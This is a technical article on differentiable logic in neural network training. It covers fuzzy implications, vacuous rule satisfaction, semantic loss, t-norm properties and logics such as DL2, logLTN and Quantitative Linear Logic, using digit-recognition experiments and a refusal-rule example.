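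A correction can be right in nearly every case and still do harm. If 1% of requests are dangerous, lowering the danger estimate d is right 99% of the time, and so is a detector that always outputs 0. The share of correct corrections depends mostly on how rare the antecedent is. The rule needs a detector that still recognises the rare dangerous requests, but it never raises d. Something else has to, such as labelled examples of dangerous requests in the task loss.

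The raven argument also has no force when the antecedent is known to be true. A well-studied digit experiment creates exactly that situation.

### Learning a digit from a rule

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced the labels of all the 6s in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits with the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise 6s, or by ceasing to classify upside-down 6s as 9s.

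All five existing methods tested took the shortcut and recognised none of the 6s. With DL2, a differentiable logic, the rule held for 91.3% of the 6s, always because the network did not classify the rotated image as a 9. Overall accuracy gave little sign of the problem, staying at 89.3% because only about one test image in ten is a 6.

Their own method writes the rule as "the rotated image is not a 9, or the image is a 6" and gives each part a cost that is zero when the part holds. The cost of the "or" is a weighted sum:

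cost = min over τ of τ · cost(not a 9) + (1 − τ) · cost(a 6)

Training adjusts the weight τ, between 0 and 1, along with the network. While τ is settling, both parts can receive a training signal, whereas a plain minimum trains one at a time. For "and", the weights maximise the sum instead. The method also estimates the typical size of the violations during training to balance the rule loss against the task loss, so nobody has to set that balance by hand. Li and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 98.8%, with 97.7% of the 6s recognised. On USPS, a different set of handwritten digits, the same network recognised 75.2% of the 6s.

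The formula does not make clear why this avoids the shortcut. Minimising over τ moves the weight to whichever part has the lower cost, which may well be "not a 9". Once τ has settled, the cost is the plain minimum again, so the success must depend on what happens before then.

A later replication suggests that it is fragile. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) trained eight systems on the same task, running each ten times with 10,000 training examples and five passes through the data. Every example contained a labelled digit, an unlabelled 6 and a rotated copy of that 6. The table gives the results, and its last three columns cover only the 6s.

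| System | Overall accuracy, MNIST | Rotated 6 not classified as 9, MNIST | 6s recognised, MNIST | 6s recognised, USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% | 3.1% |
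| MatLP | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% | 42.4% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% | 56.6% |

DeepProbLog, NeurASP and DeepStochLog combine neural networks with different kinds of logic program, and Takemura and Inoue propose MatLP. The method of Li and colleagues recognised no 6s this time, even though the comparison used their published code. The short training may be the cause.

Irrelevant cases cannot explain these failures, because every image the rule applied to was a 6. A more likely cause is the missing label. Since 6 is never the correct answer for a labelled image, the task loss lowers the score for "6" on all of them. Suppose the network gives an upside-down 6 a probability of 0.7 of being a 9, and the upright image a probability of 0.001 of being a 6. Reichenbach pushes the probability of "6" up with a strength of 0.7 and that of "9" down with a strength of about 1. On the raw scores,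 each push is multiplied by x(1 − x), where x is the probability, so the strengths become 0.0007 and 0.21, and the push to lower "9" is about 300 times stronger than the push to raise "6".

MatLP encodes logic programs as matrices. Takemura and Inoue's formulas do not support their explanation that it succeeds because this encoding forces each predicate close to 0 or 1, making the network commit to a digit. Let d be the truth degree of "the rotated image is a 9" and r that of "the image is a 6". The rule's violation is d − r when d is larger and 0 otherwise. The loss is the negative logarithm of the Łukasiewicz implication, so it is zero at d = r = 0.5, where the network has not committed to a digit. The eight systems also encode the rule in different ways, so the table compares whole systems and does not show which implication is best. When Takemura and Inoue hid the 9s instead of the 6s,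 MatLP recognised 65.6% of the 9s and DeepStochLog 96.2%, while all the other systems with a rule scored 0.

A direct comparison of t-norms used another task, in which a network sees two digits and learns only from their sum. Digit accuracy was 91.7% with the product t-norm, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. Computing the product through logarithms gave 90.5%, although it is mathematically the same function, so differences of about a point probably mean little. MatLP scored 88.5% in this comparison and 95.4% in another table for the same task. The rules had to combine two digits, so the comparison is informative about the choice of "and", but much less so about satisfying a rule by making its antecedent false.

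A network can also learn the wrong concepts while satisfying rules whose antecedents are true. Takemura and Inoue trained systems on images of just four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 gets all four sums right. The best system classified only 41.1% of the digits correctly. No choice of connective can fix this, because the wrong reading satisfies the rules with truth degrees of 0 and 1, where all the connectives agree. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, and NeurASP's accuracy rose to 97.4%. MatLP reached just 68.3% and needed two more sums to reach 99.5%.

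### Coverage and non-vacuous scores

Vacuous satisfaction also inflates the score of a finished system. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 100 dangerous requests, and the system refuses 60 of them. If all the truth degrees are 0 or 1, every fuzzy implication gives a score of 1 to the 9,900 harmless requests and the 60 refusals, and 0 to the other 40 conversations. The average is 0.996, but a system that never refused anything would still average 0.99. Over the dangerous requests, the only ones the rule applies to, the first system averages 0.60.

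Sulc and Naddour (2025) encountered this problem in *Modal Logic Neural Networks* when checking networks that learn how strongly the items in a set are linked. One check was for transitivity: if u links to v and v links to w, then u should link to w. They scored it with Łukasiewicz connectives, which make the antecedent 0 whenever the strengths of the first two links sum to 1 or less. The rule is then satisfied whatever the strength of the link from u to w.

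Their solution is to report more than the average. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the antecedent is above 0, and the non-vacuous score is the average over those cases alone. Since all the other cases score 1, the three numbers are related:

average = 1 − coverage · (1 − non-vacuous score)

They also compute a baseline by randomly shuffling the links 100 times and scoring the result, which shows how high the score would be without real structure.

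| What the rule was about | Average | Coverage | Non-vacuous score | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links learned from coloured graphs | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| Links between states of an aircraft engine | 1.000 | 0.00 | undefined | undefined |
| Trust between six AI agents | 1.000 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.937 |

The coloured graphs have the same average and coverage as the refusal example, and their links are no more transitive than shuffled links. The engine's perfect average is uninformative because the rule never applied. The trust scores are high and not vacuous, but shuffling hardly lowers them.

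A shuffled baseline is useful for refusals too. If the system refuses 60 of the 100 dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, reassigning its refusals to random conversations would give a non-vacuous score of about 0.016, far below 0.60. If it refuses 60% of all requests, the baseline is also 0.60, and its refusals are unrelated to whether a request is dangerous. Low coverage also makes the score less certain. With only 100 dangerous requests, a rate of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.69.

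A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so coverage computed directly from a classifier's output would always be 1. Weighting each request by its danger estimate d instead can make the refusal rate badly wrong. Suppose the 100 dangerous requests have d = 0.95 and the 9,900 harmless ones have d = 0.02. The harmless requests' total weight is then 198, against 95 for the dangerous ones. If the system refuses none of the harmless requests, the weighted refusal rate is 0.19 instead of 0.60. Counting only requests with d above a threshold such as 0.5 gives the right answer here.

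The non-vacuous score still depends on the detector. If the detector misses 30 of the 40 dangerous requests that the system failed to refuse, coverage drops from 0.01 to 0.007 and the non-vacuous score rises from 0.60 to 0.86, even though the replies are the same. Checking the detector against a random sample labelled by people would reveal the error. In a sample of 2,000 conversations, about 20 should be dangerous, and the detector would miss about six of them.

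## How does semantic loss differ from a fuzzy score?

A fuzzy score combines truth degrees one connective at a time. Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced, treats a network's outputs as probabilities and computes the probability that the whole rule holds. It requires no choice of t-norm, but it requires an assumption about how the outputs are related, usually that they are independent.

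### Computing the loss

The calculation goes through every combination of true and false for the predicates, keeps the combinations that satisfy the rule, and adds up their probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total:

semantic loss = −log Σ (Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pⱼ))

The sum runs over the satisfying combinations. Within each one, i runs over the predicates that are true and j over those that are false. For the refusal rule at d = 0.7 and r = 0.4, there are four combinations:

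| Request | Reply | Probability | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Refuses | 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.28 | Yes |
| Dangerous | Does not refuse | 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42 | No |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.12 | Yes |
| Harmless | Does not refuse | 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes |

The satisfying combinations add up to 0.58, so the loss is −log 0.58, or 0.54.

For "exactly one of a and b", two combinations satisfy the rule. With both predicates at 0.5, each combination has probability 0.25, for a total of 0.5. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the total is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the rule is written as "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", the product connectives give 0.5625 and 0.828 instead, because they multiply the probabilities of the two halves as though the halves were independent. With both predicates at 0.5, each half has probability 0.75. But if at least one of a and b is true, the probability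 that they are not both true is only 2/3, so the probability that both halves hold is 0.75 · 2/3 = 0.5.

With ten digits all at 0.1, the probability that exactly one is true is 10 · 0.1 · 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, whereas the Łukasiewicz "or" counted "at least one digit" as fully true. Semantic loss therefore pushes the network away from such even predictions and towards a single digit. Xu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 100 labelled images and applied the loss to the unlabelled ones, which raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Penalising uncertain predictions directly, without any logic, gave 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from making the predictions more confident. With labels for every image, semantic loss made almost no difference, because the network's outputs already satisfied the rule.

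### Equivalent wordings

Two wordings of a rule are equivalent in ordinary logic if the same combinations of truth values satisfy both. Semantic loss depends only on which combinations satisfy the rule, so equivalent wordings have the same loss. For example, "p and p" has the same loss as "p", and every tautology has a loss of 0.

Xu and colleagues derive this property from the axiom that a rule must have at least as high a loss as any rule it implies. Equivalent rules imply each other, so their losses must be equal. With further axioms, including one based on drawing the outputs independently, they prove that semantic loss is the only function that satisfies all the axioms, up to a constant factor.

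The guarantee covers a single formula, and splitting a rule into separate losses can still change the total. Suppose a reply to a dangerous request must refuse and explain why, and all three predicates have probability 0.5. As one rule, this has probability 0.625. As two rules, each has probability 0.75, and adding their losses amounts to multiplying those probabilities, which gives 0.5625. The results differ because the possibility that the request is harmless is counted once in each separate loss.

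### When it equals the product score

If the outputs are independent and two parts of a formula, A and B, share no predicates, then A and B are independent too. The probability of "A and B" is then the product of their probabilities, and the probability of "A or B" is their sum minus that product, which are the rules the product connectives use. When each predicate appears only once in the formula, this holds at every step, so the product score is the exact probability and its negative logarithm is the semantic loss.

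The refusal rule meets this condition, so the Reichenbach implication equals the exact probability of the rule under independence. Semantic loss therefore has the same weakness: it can favor satisfying the rule vacuously. The logarithm changes only the size of the steps, so on the dangerous request with d = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the danger estimate still falls to 0 when the values can move freely. This is consistent with the failure of semantic loss in Takemura and Inoue's digit experiment.

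### The three t-norms as probabilities

Suppose 70 of 100 replies refuse and 40 explain why. At most 40 replies can do both, if every reply that explains also refuses. At least 10 must do both, because 70 and 40 add up to 10 more than the number of replies. In general, if two events have probabilities x and y, then

max(x + y − 1, 0) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(x, y)

The lower of these Fréchet bounds is the Łukasiewicz t-norm, and the upper is the Gödel t-norm. The product, 0.28 in this example, is the probability of the conjunction when the events are independent.

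The Łukasiewicz formula gives the lowest possible probability for "and" but the highest for "or", and the Gödel formula does the reverse. The bounds for "or" also apply to "if-then" when it means "not x, or y". At d = 0.7 and r = 0.4, the probability that the refusal rule holds could be anywhere from 0.4 (Kleene-Dienes) to 0.7 (Łukasiewicz), and it is 0.58 (Reichenbach) if danger and refusal are independent.

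The bounds extend to longer conjunctions. With ten conditions at 0.95, the probability that all hold is between 0.5 and 0.95. The product score of 0.60 is near the bottom of that range and too low if the conditions tend to fail together.

For a single request, only the correlation that remains given the input matters. Suppose an ambiguous request has two equally likely readings, and "the request is dangerous" and "the user means harm" are both true under one and both false under the other. Each predicate has probability 0.5, and the probability that both are true is also 0.5, but the product gives 0.25. If a rule requires a refusal when both hold, the product halves the estimated probability that a reply that doesn't refuse violates the rule. For predicates that exclude each other, the product is too high. If a traffic light is equally likely to be red or green, "red and green" has probability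 0, but the product gives 0.25.

The minimum would be right for the ambiguous request and Łukasiewicz for the traffic light, so the best "and" depends on how the predicates are related. A single rule may contain predicate pairs of both kinds.

These readings apply to one connective at a time. A nested formula mixes optimistic and pessimistic steps, so its score may be neither the lower nor the upper bound on its probability. For example, when a and b are at 0.4 and c is at 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic gives "(a or b) and c" a score of 0.3, but the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. When two variables are both at 0.5, the probability that exactly one is true could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the Łukasiewicz scores for the two wordings of "exactly one" happen to be 0 and 1.

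Semantic loss handles repeated predicates correctly but, in its usual form, treats different predicates as independent. Adding up the probabilities of satisfying combinations is called *weighted model counting*, and it does not require independence. *ULLER* (2024), which proposes a common language for systems that combine learning and logic, allows each probability to depend on earlier variables. The probability that the refusal rule holds would then be 1 − P(dangerous) · P(no refusal, given danger). If danger and refusal each have probability 0.5 but always occur together, this gives 1, whereas assuming independence gives 0.75.

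### The cost of counting

Computing a fuzzy score takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Semantic loss can take much longer because it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false values that satisfy the rule. A rule with n predicates has 2ⁿ combinations, about a million for 20 predicates and a billion for 30. For an arbitrary rule, computing this sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check, and no known method is fast for every rule.

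Many rules have enough structure for a shortcut. Before training, a program can compile the rule into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates that is decomposable and deterministic. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) defines these properties. In a decomposable circuit, the inputs to each "and" share no predicates, so multiplying their probabilities is correct if the outputs are independent. In a deterministic circuit, no two inputs to an "or" can both be true, so adding their probabilities is correct because there is no overlap to subtract.

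"(a and not b) or (not a and b)" has both properties. When a and b are both 0.5, it gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The product "or" gives 0.4375 because it subtracts 0.0625 for an overlap that cannot occur. The other wording, "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", is not decomposable, because a and b appear on both sides of the "and".

One pass up the circuit computes the probability and one pass down computes the derivatives, each in time proportional to the circuit's size. Xu and colleagues report that this reduces the work for the rule "exactly one of n" from roughly n² steps to n. The circuit is compiled once and reused for every training example. For some rules, though, the circuit is too large to build.

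In van Krieken's experiments, exact counting classified 4-by-4 grids of handwritten digits as valid or invalid Sudokus with 86.7% accuracy, but it ran out of time on 9-by-9 grids. Training a second network to estimate the result gave 62% accuracy on the larger grids, where guessing would give about 50%. When the task was to add two handwritten numbers, each extra digit per number made exact inference take about 100 times as long. Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, also ran out of time with four-digit numbers. A short rule containing "for all" can expand into an enormous formula when a program writes out every case.

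### The argument over independence

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that treating outputs as independent makes networks overconfident. Their example is the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. With independent outputs, the probability that the rule holds is 1 − red · green, which reaches 1 only if one of the outputs is exactly 0. The network therefore has to become certain that a particular light is off, even if the image gives no evidence about which one. It cannot represent the belief that exactly one light is on and that red and green are equally likely, because setting both outputs to 0.5 gives the forbidden combination a probability of 0.25.

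When outputs are independent, semantic loss is zero exactly when the outputs at 0 or 1 guarantee the rule, whatever the values of the rest. For "exactly one of a and b", this happens only at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any continuous path between these points crosses a = b, where the probability of the rule is at most 0.5. A network that has settled on the wrong option would therefore have to go through a region of high loss to reach the right one.

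Łukasiewicz connectives don't push the outputs towards certainty. They make the traffic-light rule fully true whenever red + green ≤ 1, so there is no loss when both outputs are 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest that this may be why Łukasiewicz often works well in realistic settings. But zero loss no longer means the rule is certain to hold. If the two outputs were independent, both would be true a quarter of the time, which breaks the rule.

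Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) blame the training data instead in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They represented each light by a handwritten 1 for "on" or 0 for "off", and labelled each pair of images only with whether it obeyed the rule. Pairs that obeyed the rule had the usual loss, −log P(rule), and pairs that broke it had −log(1 − P(rule)). Two independent networks trained on both kinds of pairs learned to recognise the individual lights almost perfectly. When trained without the rule-breaking pairs, the networks always classified both lights as off.

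The loss without negative examples matches the definition that Xu and colleagues gave, which has no term for violations, although Faronius and Dos Martires call it a truncated version of the original. A rule about what is possible often has no negative examples, since no working traffic light shows red and green together. The refusal rule does have them, in conversations that people have labelled as violations. The loss on these examples would be −log(d·(1 − r)), which pushes the danger estimate d up, something the rule alone never does. This suits a monitor that estimates d and r from finished conversations. It would be a mistake to use it in training the system that writes the replies, because it also pushes r down.

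The rejoinder is that negative examples are not enough for some tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, labelled only with whether the two digits differed. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets all the labels right. In all 20 runs the network learned to predict the labels, but in 11 it swapped the digits. A network that treats the two digits as independent cannot stay uncertain between the two readings and still predict the labels. If it gives each image a 0.5 probability of being a 1, it also gives "different" a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for every pair.

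A network with a separate output for each of the four possible pairs can split its probability evenly between "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" when the digits differ. After training, it gave 0.5 to each, but this required a different loss, one that rewards spreading the probability evenly over the pairs that fit the label. Semantic loss is zero for any division of probability among satisfying combinations, so it does not favor an even one. Faronius and Dos Martires found that a network with four outputs and no such reward put most of its probability on one permitted combination, whatever the image showed.

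The two sides' main claims are compatible. Independence does little harm when the labels and rules leave only one reading of the data, as in the traffic-light experiment with negative examples. When several readings fit, it prevents the network from representing the uncertainty between them. Averaging several independent predictions is a partial remedy that takes little computation. For example, giving equal weight to "red on, green off" and "red off, green on" achieves zero loss and exactly represents a belief that a single independent prediction cannot. According to van Krieken and colleagues, complicated rules may need exponentially many such predictions to represent every permitted belief.

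### How often trained networks obey the rule

Semantic loss is a penalty applied during training, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained network will satisfy the constraint. Xu and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In the first, a network had to mark the edges of a shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid. Adding semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7% to 70%, and the share with every edge correct from 6% to 29%. In the second, a network predicted how people would rank four types of sushi. Valid rankings rose from 3% to 55%, and fully correct ones from 1% to 14%.

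In a larger comparison published in October 2026, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*) trained networks on 18 tasks with and without semantic loss. They measured consistency, the share of test predictions that satisfy the correct rule. The ranges in the table cover a formula written by experts and equivalent formulas written by language models.

| Task | Consistency without the rule | With semantic loss |
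|---|---|---|
| Kand-Logic (patterns of coloured shapes) | 0.19 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Sudoku | 0.11 | 0.23–0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.63 | 0.70–0.73 |
| ROAD-R (driving scenes) | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sushi rankings | 0.06 | 0.88–0.97 |

Equivalent formulas have the same semantic loss, so the wide range for Sudoku must come from something else, such as random variation between runs or differences in implementation. Higher consistency did not always mean better predictions. On the sushi task, the network trained with the experts' formula learned what a ranking looks like but little more about people's tastes. Its consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.88, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.16 to 0.18.

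Rounding can partly explain why a prediction with a low semantic loss still breaks a rule. Suppose the rule requires at least one of ten outputs to be true, and each has a probability of 0.4. The rule holds with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 0.994, so the semantic loss is almost zero. But if the program counts an output as true only when its probability is above 0.5, as it did for most tasks in this comparison, it rounds all ten to false and the prediction breaks the rule.

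### Building the rule into the output

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a semantic probabilistic layer at the end of the network. It sets the probability of each forbidden combination to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1. If the network's original outputs are independent, that total is the probability that semantic loss uses. With the correct formula, the layer's design guarantees consistent predictions, so its consistency was 1.00 on all 18 tasks.

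The effect on accuracy varied. Compared with the network without a rule, the F1 score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 on sushi rankings and from 0.74 to 0.79 on Sudoku, but fell from 0.52 to 0.35 on CIFAR-100. The layer also needs a compiled circuit, so it has the same problem with large rules. In a comparison by van Krieken, it found 78% of the shortest paths on 12-by-12 maps from a computer game and ran out of time on 30-by-30 maps.

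Even when a layer guarantees that a rule holds, the rule can hold vacuously. For the dangerous request with d = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the layer removes "dangerous, does not refuse", which had a probability of 0.855. After rescaling, "dangerous, refuses" has a probability of 0.31 and "harmless, does not refuse" has 0.66, so the layer's most likely output satisfies the rule by classifying the request as harmless. Fixing the danger estimate at 1 would leave refusal as the only permitted output.

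The layer also enforces any formula it receives, even a wrong one. When Bortolotti and colleagues had language models write the formulas from less detailed descriptions, one formula for the driving scenes was so wrong that none of the resulting predictions satisfied the real rule. Formulas that allowed too many combinations did little damage, because the network learned from the labels to avoid the extra ones. The damage was much greater when a formula ruled out correct answers, because training cannot make the layer output a combination its formula forbids.

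## Can a connective keep both the logical laws and a useful gradient?

Semantic loss gives equivalent wordings the same score, but it can take exponential time to compute. Connectives are much cheaper, so several groups have looked for an "and" that obeys the laws of ordinary logic and also sends a training signal to every part of a rule. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, found that no "and" can have all three of these properties:

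- Idempotence: "p and p" has the same score as "p".
- Associativity: "(p and q) and r" has the same score as "p and (q and r)".
- Shadow-lifting: raising the score of any one part raises the score of the whole.

Any two of them are compatible. The minimum is idempotent and associative, the product is associative and shadow-lifting, and the plain average is idempotent and shadow-lifting. (The average is not associative. Averaging 1 with 0 and the result with another 0 gives 0.25, but averaging the two zeros first gives 0.5.)

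### Why the three properties conflict

Suppose an operation A has all three properties, and take shadow-lifting to mean that A strictly increases with each input. Associativity and idempotence give

A(a, A(a, b)) = A(A(a, a), b) = A(a, b)

So combining a with A(a, b) gives the same result as combining a with b. A strictly increasing function never gives the same result for two different inputs, so A(a, b) = b. The same argument applied to A(A(a, b), b) gives A(a, b) = a, so any two truth degrees a and b would have to be equal.

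Varnai and Dimarogonas define shadow-lifting more weakly, requiring positive slopes only where all the inputs are equal. The conflict remains if A is smooth there. If the first input is fixed at a and f(b) = A(a, b), the equation above becomes f(f(b)) = f(b). Since f(a) = a, the chain rule at b = a makes the slope of f equal to its own square, so the slope is 0 or 1. Shadow-lifting excludes 0, so the slope must be 1 for each input. But by idempotence, raising both inputs by the same small amount raises the result by that amount, so the two slopes must add up to 1, not 2.

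Varnai and Dimarogonas give only an example, comparing the scores 1, 1, 1 + ε with 1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε. An associative "and" that ignores repetition reduces both sets to 1 and 1 + ε, although the second set should score higher. They present this as a conflict between shadow-lifting and associativity, without mentioning that ignoring repetition is idempotence. Flinkow and colleagues repeat the claim that no "and" can be both associative and shadow-lifting. That is false, because the product is both, and their own table lists it as shadow-lifting.

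Every t-norm is associative by definition, but only the minimum, which is the Gödel "and", is idempotent. Shadow-lifting requires the result to increase with each input. The product has this property, but the minimum lacks it, and so does the Łukasiewicz t-norm, whose gradient vanishes when the inputs are low. Flinkow and colleagues call the product the only shadow-lifting t-norm, but this holds only for the t-norms they compare. For example, the t-norm 1/(1/x + 1/y − 1), generated by 1/x − 1, also increases with each input. Two inputs of 0.5 give 0.33, and raising one to 0.6 gives 0.375.

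### DL2: adding and multiplying penalties

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) introduces a logic for training neural networks that scores rules by penalty. A penalty of 0 means the rule holds, and a larger penalty means a worse violation. The comparison "x ≤ y" has the penalty max(x − y, 0). "And" adds penalties, and "or" multiplies them. There is no formula for "not", so the system rewrites "not (x ≤ y)" as "y < x", and it treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B".

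Suppose danger d is 0.7, refusal r is 0.4, and the rule is "if d is at least 0.5, then r is at least 0.5". The penalty is 0.2 for "d < 0.5" and 0.1 for "r ≥ 0.5", and the rule's penalty is their product, 0.02. The slope for each part is the other part's penalty, so training raises r with a strength of 0.2 and lowers d with a strength of 0.1. This favours the part that is closer to satisfied.

In DL2, every violated part of an "and" has a slope of 1, however badly the other parts are violated. This avoids a weakness of the product, whose gradient is smallest when several parts are low together. Repeating a condition doubles its penalty, though, so DL2's "and" is not idempotent.

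DL2 keeps the law that "or" distributes over "and", which the product and Łukasiewicz connectives break. Since a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c, the rule "if the request is dangerous, the reply refuses and explains why" has the same penalty as the total for two separate rules, one for refusing and one for explaining.

Multiplying penalties to represent "or" causes trouble when the penalties exceed 1. If two alternatives have penalties of 3 and 4, their "or" has a penalty of 12, so adding a second way to satisfy the rule increases the penalty. In units ten times as large, the penalties are 0.3 and 0.4, and their "or" has a penalty of 0.12, which is lower than either.

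DL2's penalty for a violated comparison also depends on the absolute difference, so "21 ≤ 20" has a penalty of 1, while "21,000 ≤ 20,000" has a penalty of 1,000. For their fuzzy logics, Flinkow and colleagues instead divide the difference by the sum of the two magnitudes, which makes both violations about 2.4%.

### The robustness measure for signal temporal logic

Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity. They were designing rewards for robots that learn tasks written in signal temporal logic, where each condition has a margin that is positive if the condition holds. They wanted the combined score to have the correct sign, to lie between the lowest and highest margins, and to double when every margin doubles. If all the margins ρᵢ are positive, their "and" is a weighted average:

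score = Σ wᵢ·ρᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = e^(−ν·(ρᵢ − ρ_min)/ρ_min)

The lowest margin, ρ_min, has a weight of 1, and higher margins have smaller weights. A larger ν brings the score closer to the minimum. A similar formula keeps the score negative when at least one margin is negative.

With ν = 3, the value Varnai and Dimarogonas use in their simulations, two margins of 1 give a score of 1. Raising one margin to 1.5 increases the score to 1.09, but raising it to 2 lowers the score to 1.05, and for much larger values the score returns to 1. They prove that their requirements make a drop like this unavoidable. Smoothness, the correct sign and proportional scaling together force the score back to the lower margin as the other one grows, so any initial rise must be followed by a fall.

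The same thing happens when a rule is violated. Margins of −1 and −0.5 score −0.93, but improving the second margin to 0 lowers the score to −0.97. In that range the gradient pushes the second margin down, even though both need to rise. The measure still meets Varnai and Dimarogonas's definition of shadow-lifting, which covers only equal margins, so meeting that definition does not guarantee that raising one margin will raise the overall score.

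Grouping also changes the result. Margins of 1, 1 and 1.5 give 1.05 when combined all at once, 1.09 when the two 1s are combined first, and 1.04 when 1 and 1.5 are combined first.

### logLTN: connectives on a logarithmic scale

Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023), in *logLTN*, moved the whole calculation of Logic Tensor Networks into logarithms, so that scores run from −∞ (false) to 0 (true). "And" adds the logarithms, which makes it the product in another form. "For all" averages them, so a rule's weight does not grow with the number of cases. "Or" is a smooth approximation of the maximum called LogMeanExp:

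LogMeanExp(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/α)·log((1/n)·Σ e^(α·xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the logarithm of a truth degree, and a larger α brings the result closer to the maximum. The more common LogSumExp leaves out the factor 1/n, so its result can exceed 0, which would mean a truth degree above 1. At α = 1, for example, truth degrees of 0.7 and 0.6 would combine to 1.3.

LogMeanExp, converted back to truth degrees, is the generalised mean that Logic Tensor Networks already used for "there exists", with α in place of p. It is therefore idempotent but not associative, and as an "or" it can disagree with ordinary logic even when every input is 0 or 1. Suppose a request is certainly harmless and the reply does not refuse. "Not dangerous, or refuses" should be fully true, but it scores 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.93 at α = 10, and would reach 1 only if the reply refused. "For all" also differs from "and", since two cases at 0.9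 and 0.4 score 0.6 with "for all" and 0.36 with "and".

De Morgan's laws fail as well, because "and" comes from the product and "or" from the maximum. With truth degrees of 0.7 and 0.4, "not (a and b)" is 0.72, while "not a, or not b" is 0.6 even with the exact maximum. The system always uses the second form, since applying "not" to a whole formula is awkward in logarithms. Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger prove that this rewriting never raises the score, so a rule that scores well after rewriting is at least as true in its original form.

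### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use a scale with no end in either direction. A formula's score is a cost, and lower costs are truer. Ideally, a rule holds when its cost is 0 or less. The connectives depend on a "hardness" parameter p:

a and b = (1/p)·log(e^(p·a) + e^(p·b))

a or b = −(1/p)·log(e^(−p·a) + e^(−p·b))

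not a = −a

if a then b = b − a

This "and" is LogSumExp, which is safe here because costs have no upper limit. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two costs and "or" approaches the smaller. These limits are the Gödel connectives on this reversed scale.

If one condition holds with a cost of −1 and another fails with a cost of 0.5, their "and" has a cost of 0.70 at p = 1, with slopes of 0.18 for the satisfied condition and 0.82 for the violated one. Both slopes are positive for all finite costs, so improving either condition always improves the whole. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues use this stronger definition of shadow-lifting, but they also list the signal temporal logic measure as having the property, even though it does not meet that definition.

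The logic is associative, so it cannot be idempotent. Repeating a condition adds (log 2)/p to its loss, regardless of how large the loss was. Raising p shrinks this error but concentrates the gradient on the condition with the largest loss.

| Hardness p | Cost added by repeating a condition | Share of the signal for the better of two conditions whose costs differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 27% |
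| 5 | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.005% |

At p = 10 the signal to the better condition is not zero, but it is too small to be of much use.

The soft connectives can also give a rule's cost the wrong sign. At p = 5, the "and" of ten conditions that each hold with a cost of −0.3 has a cost of 0.16, which counts as a violation. The "or" of two alternatives that both fail with a cost of 0.1 has a cost of −0.04, which counts as satisfied. The proof that the sign matches ordinary logic applies only in the limit of infinite p.

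To combine conditions, product adds values of −log x, DL2 adds penalties, and this logic adds values of e^(p·a). None of the three can be idempotent, for the same reason that the minimum has no generator.

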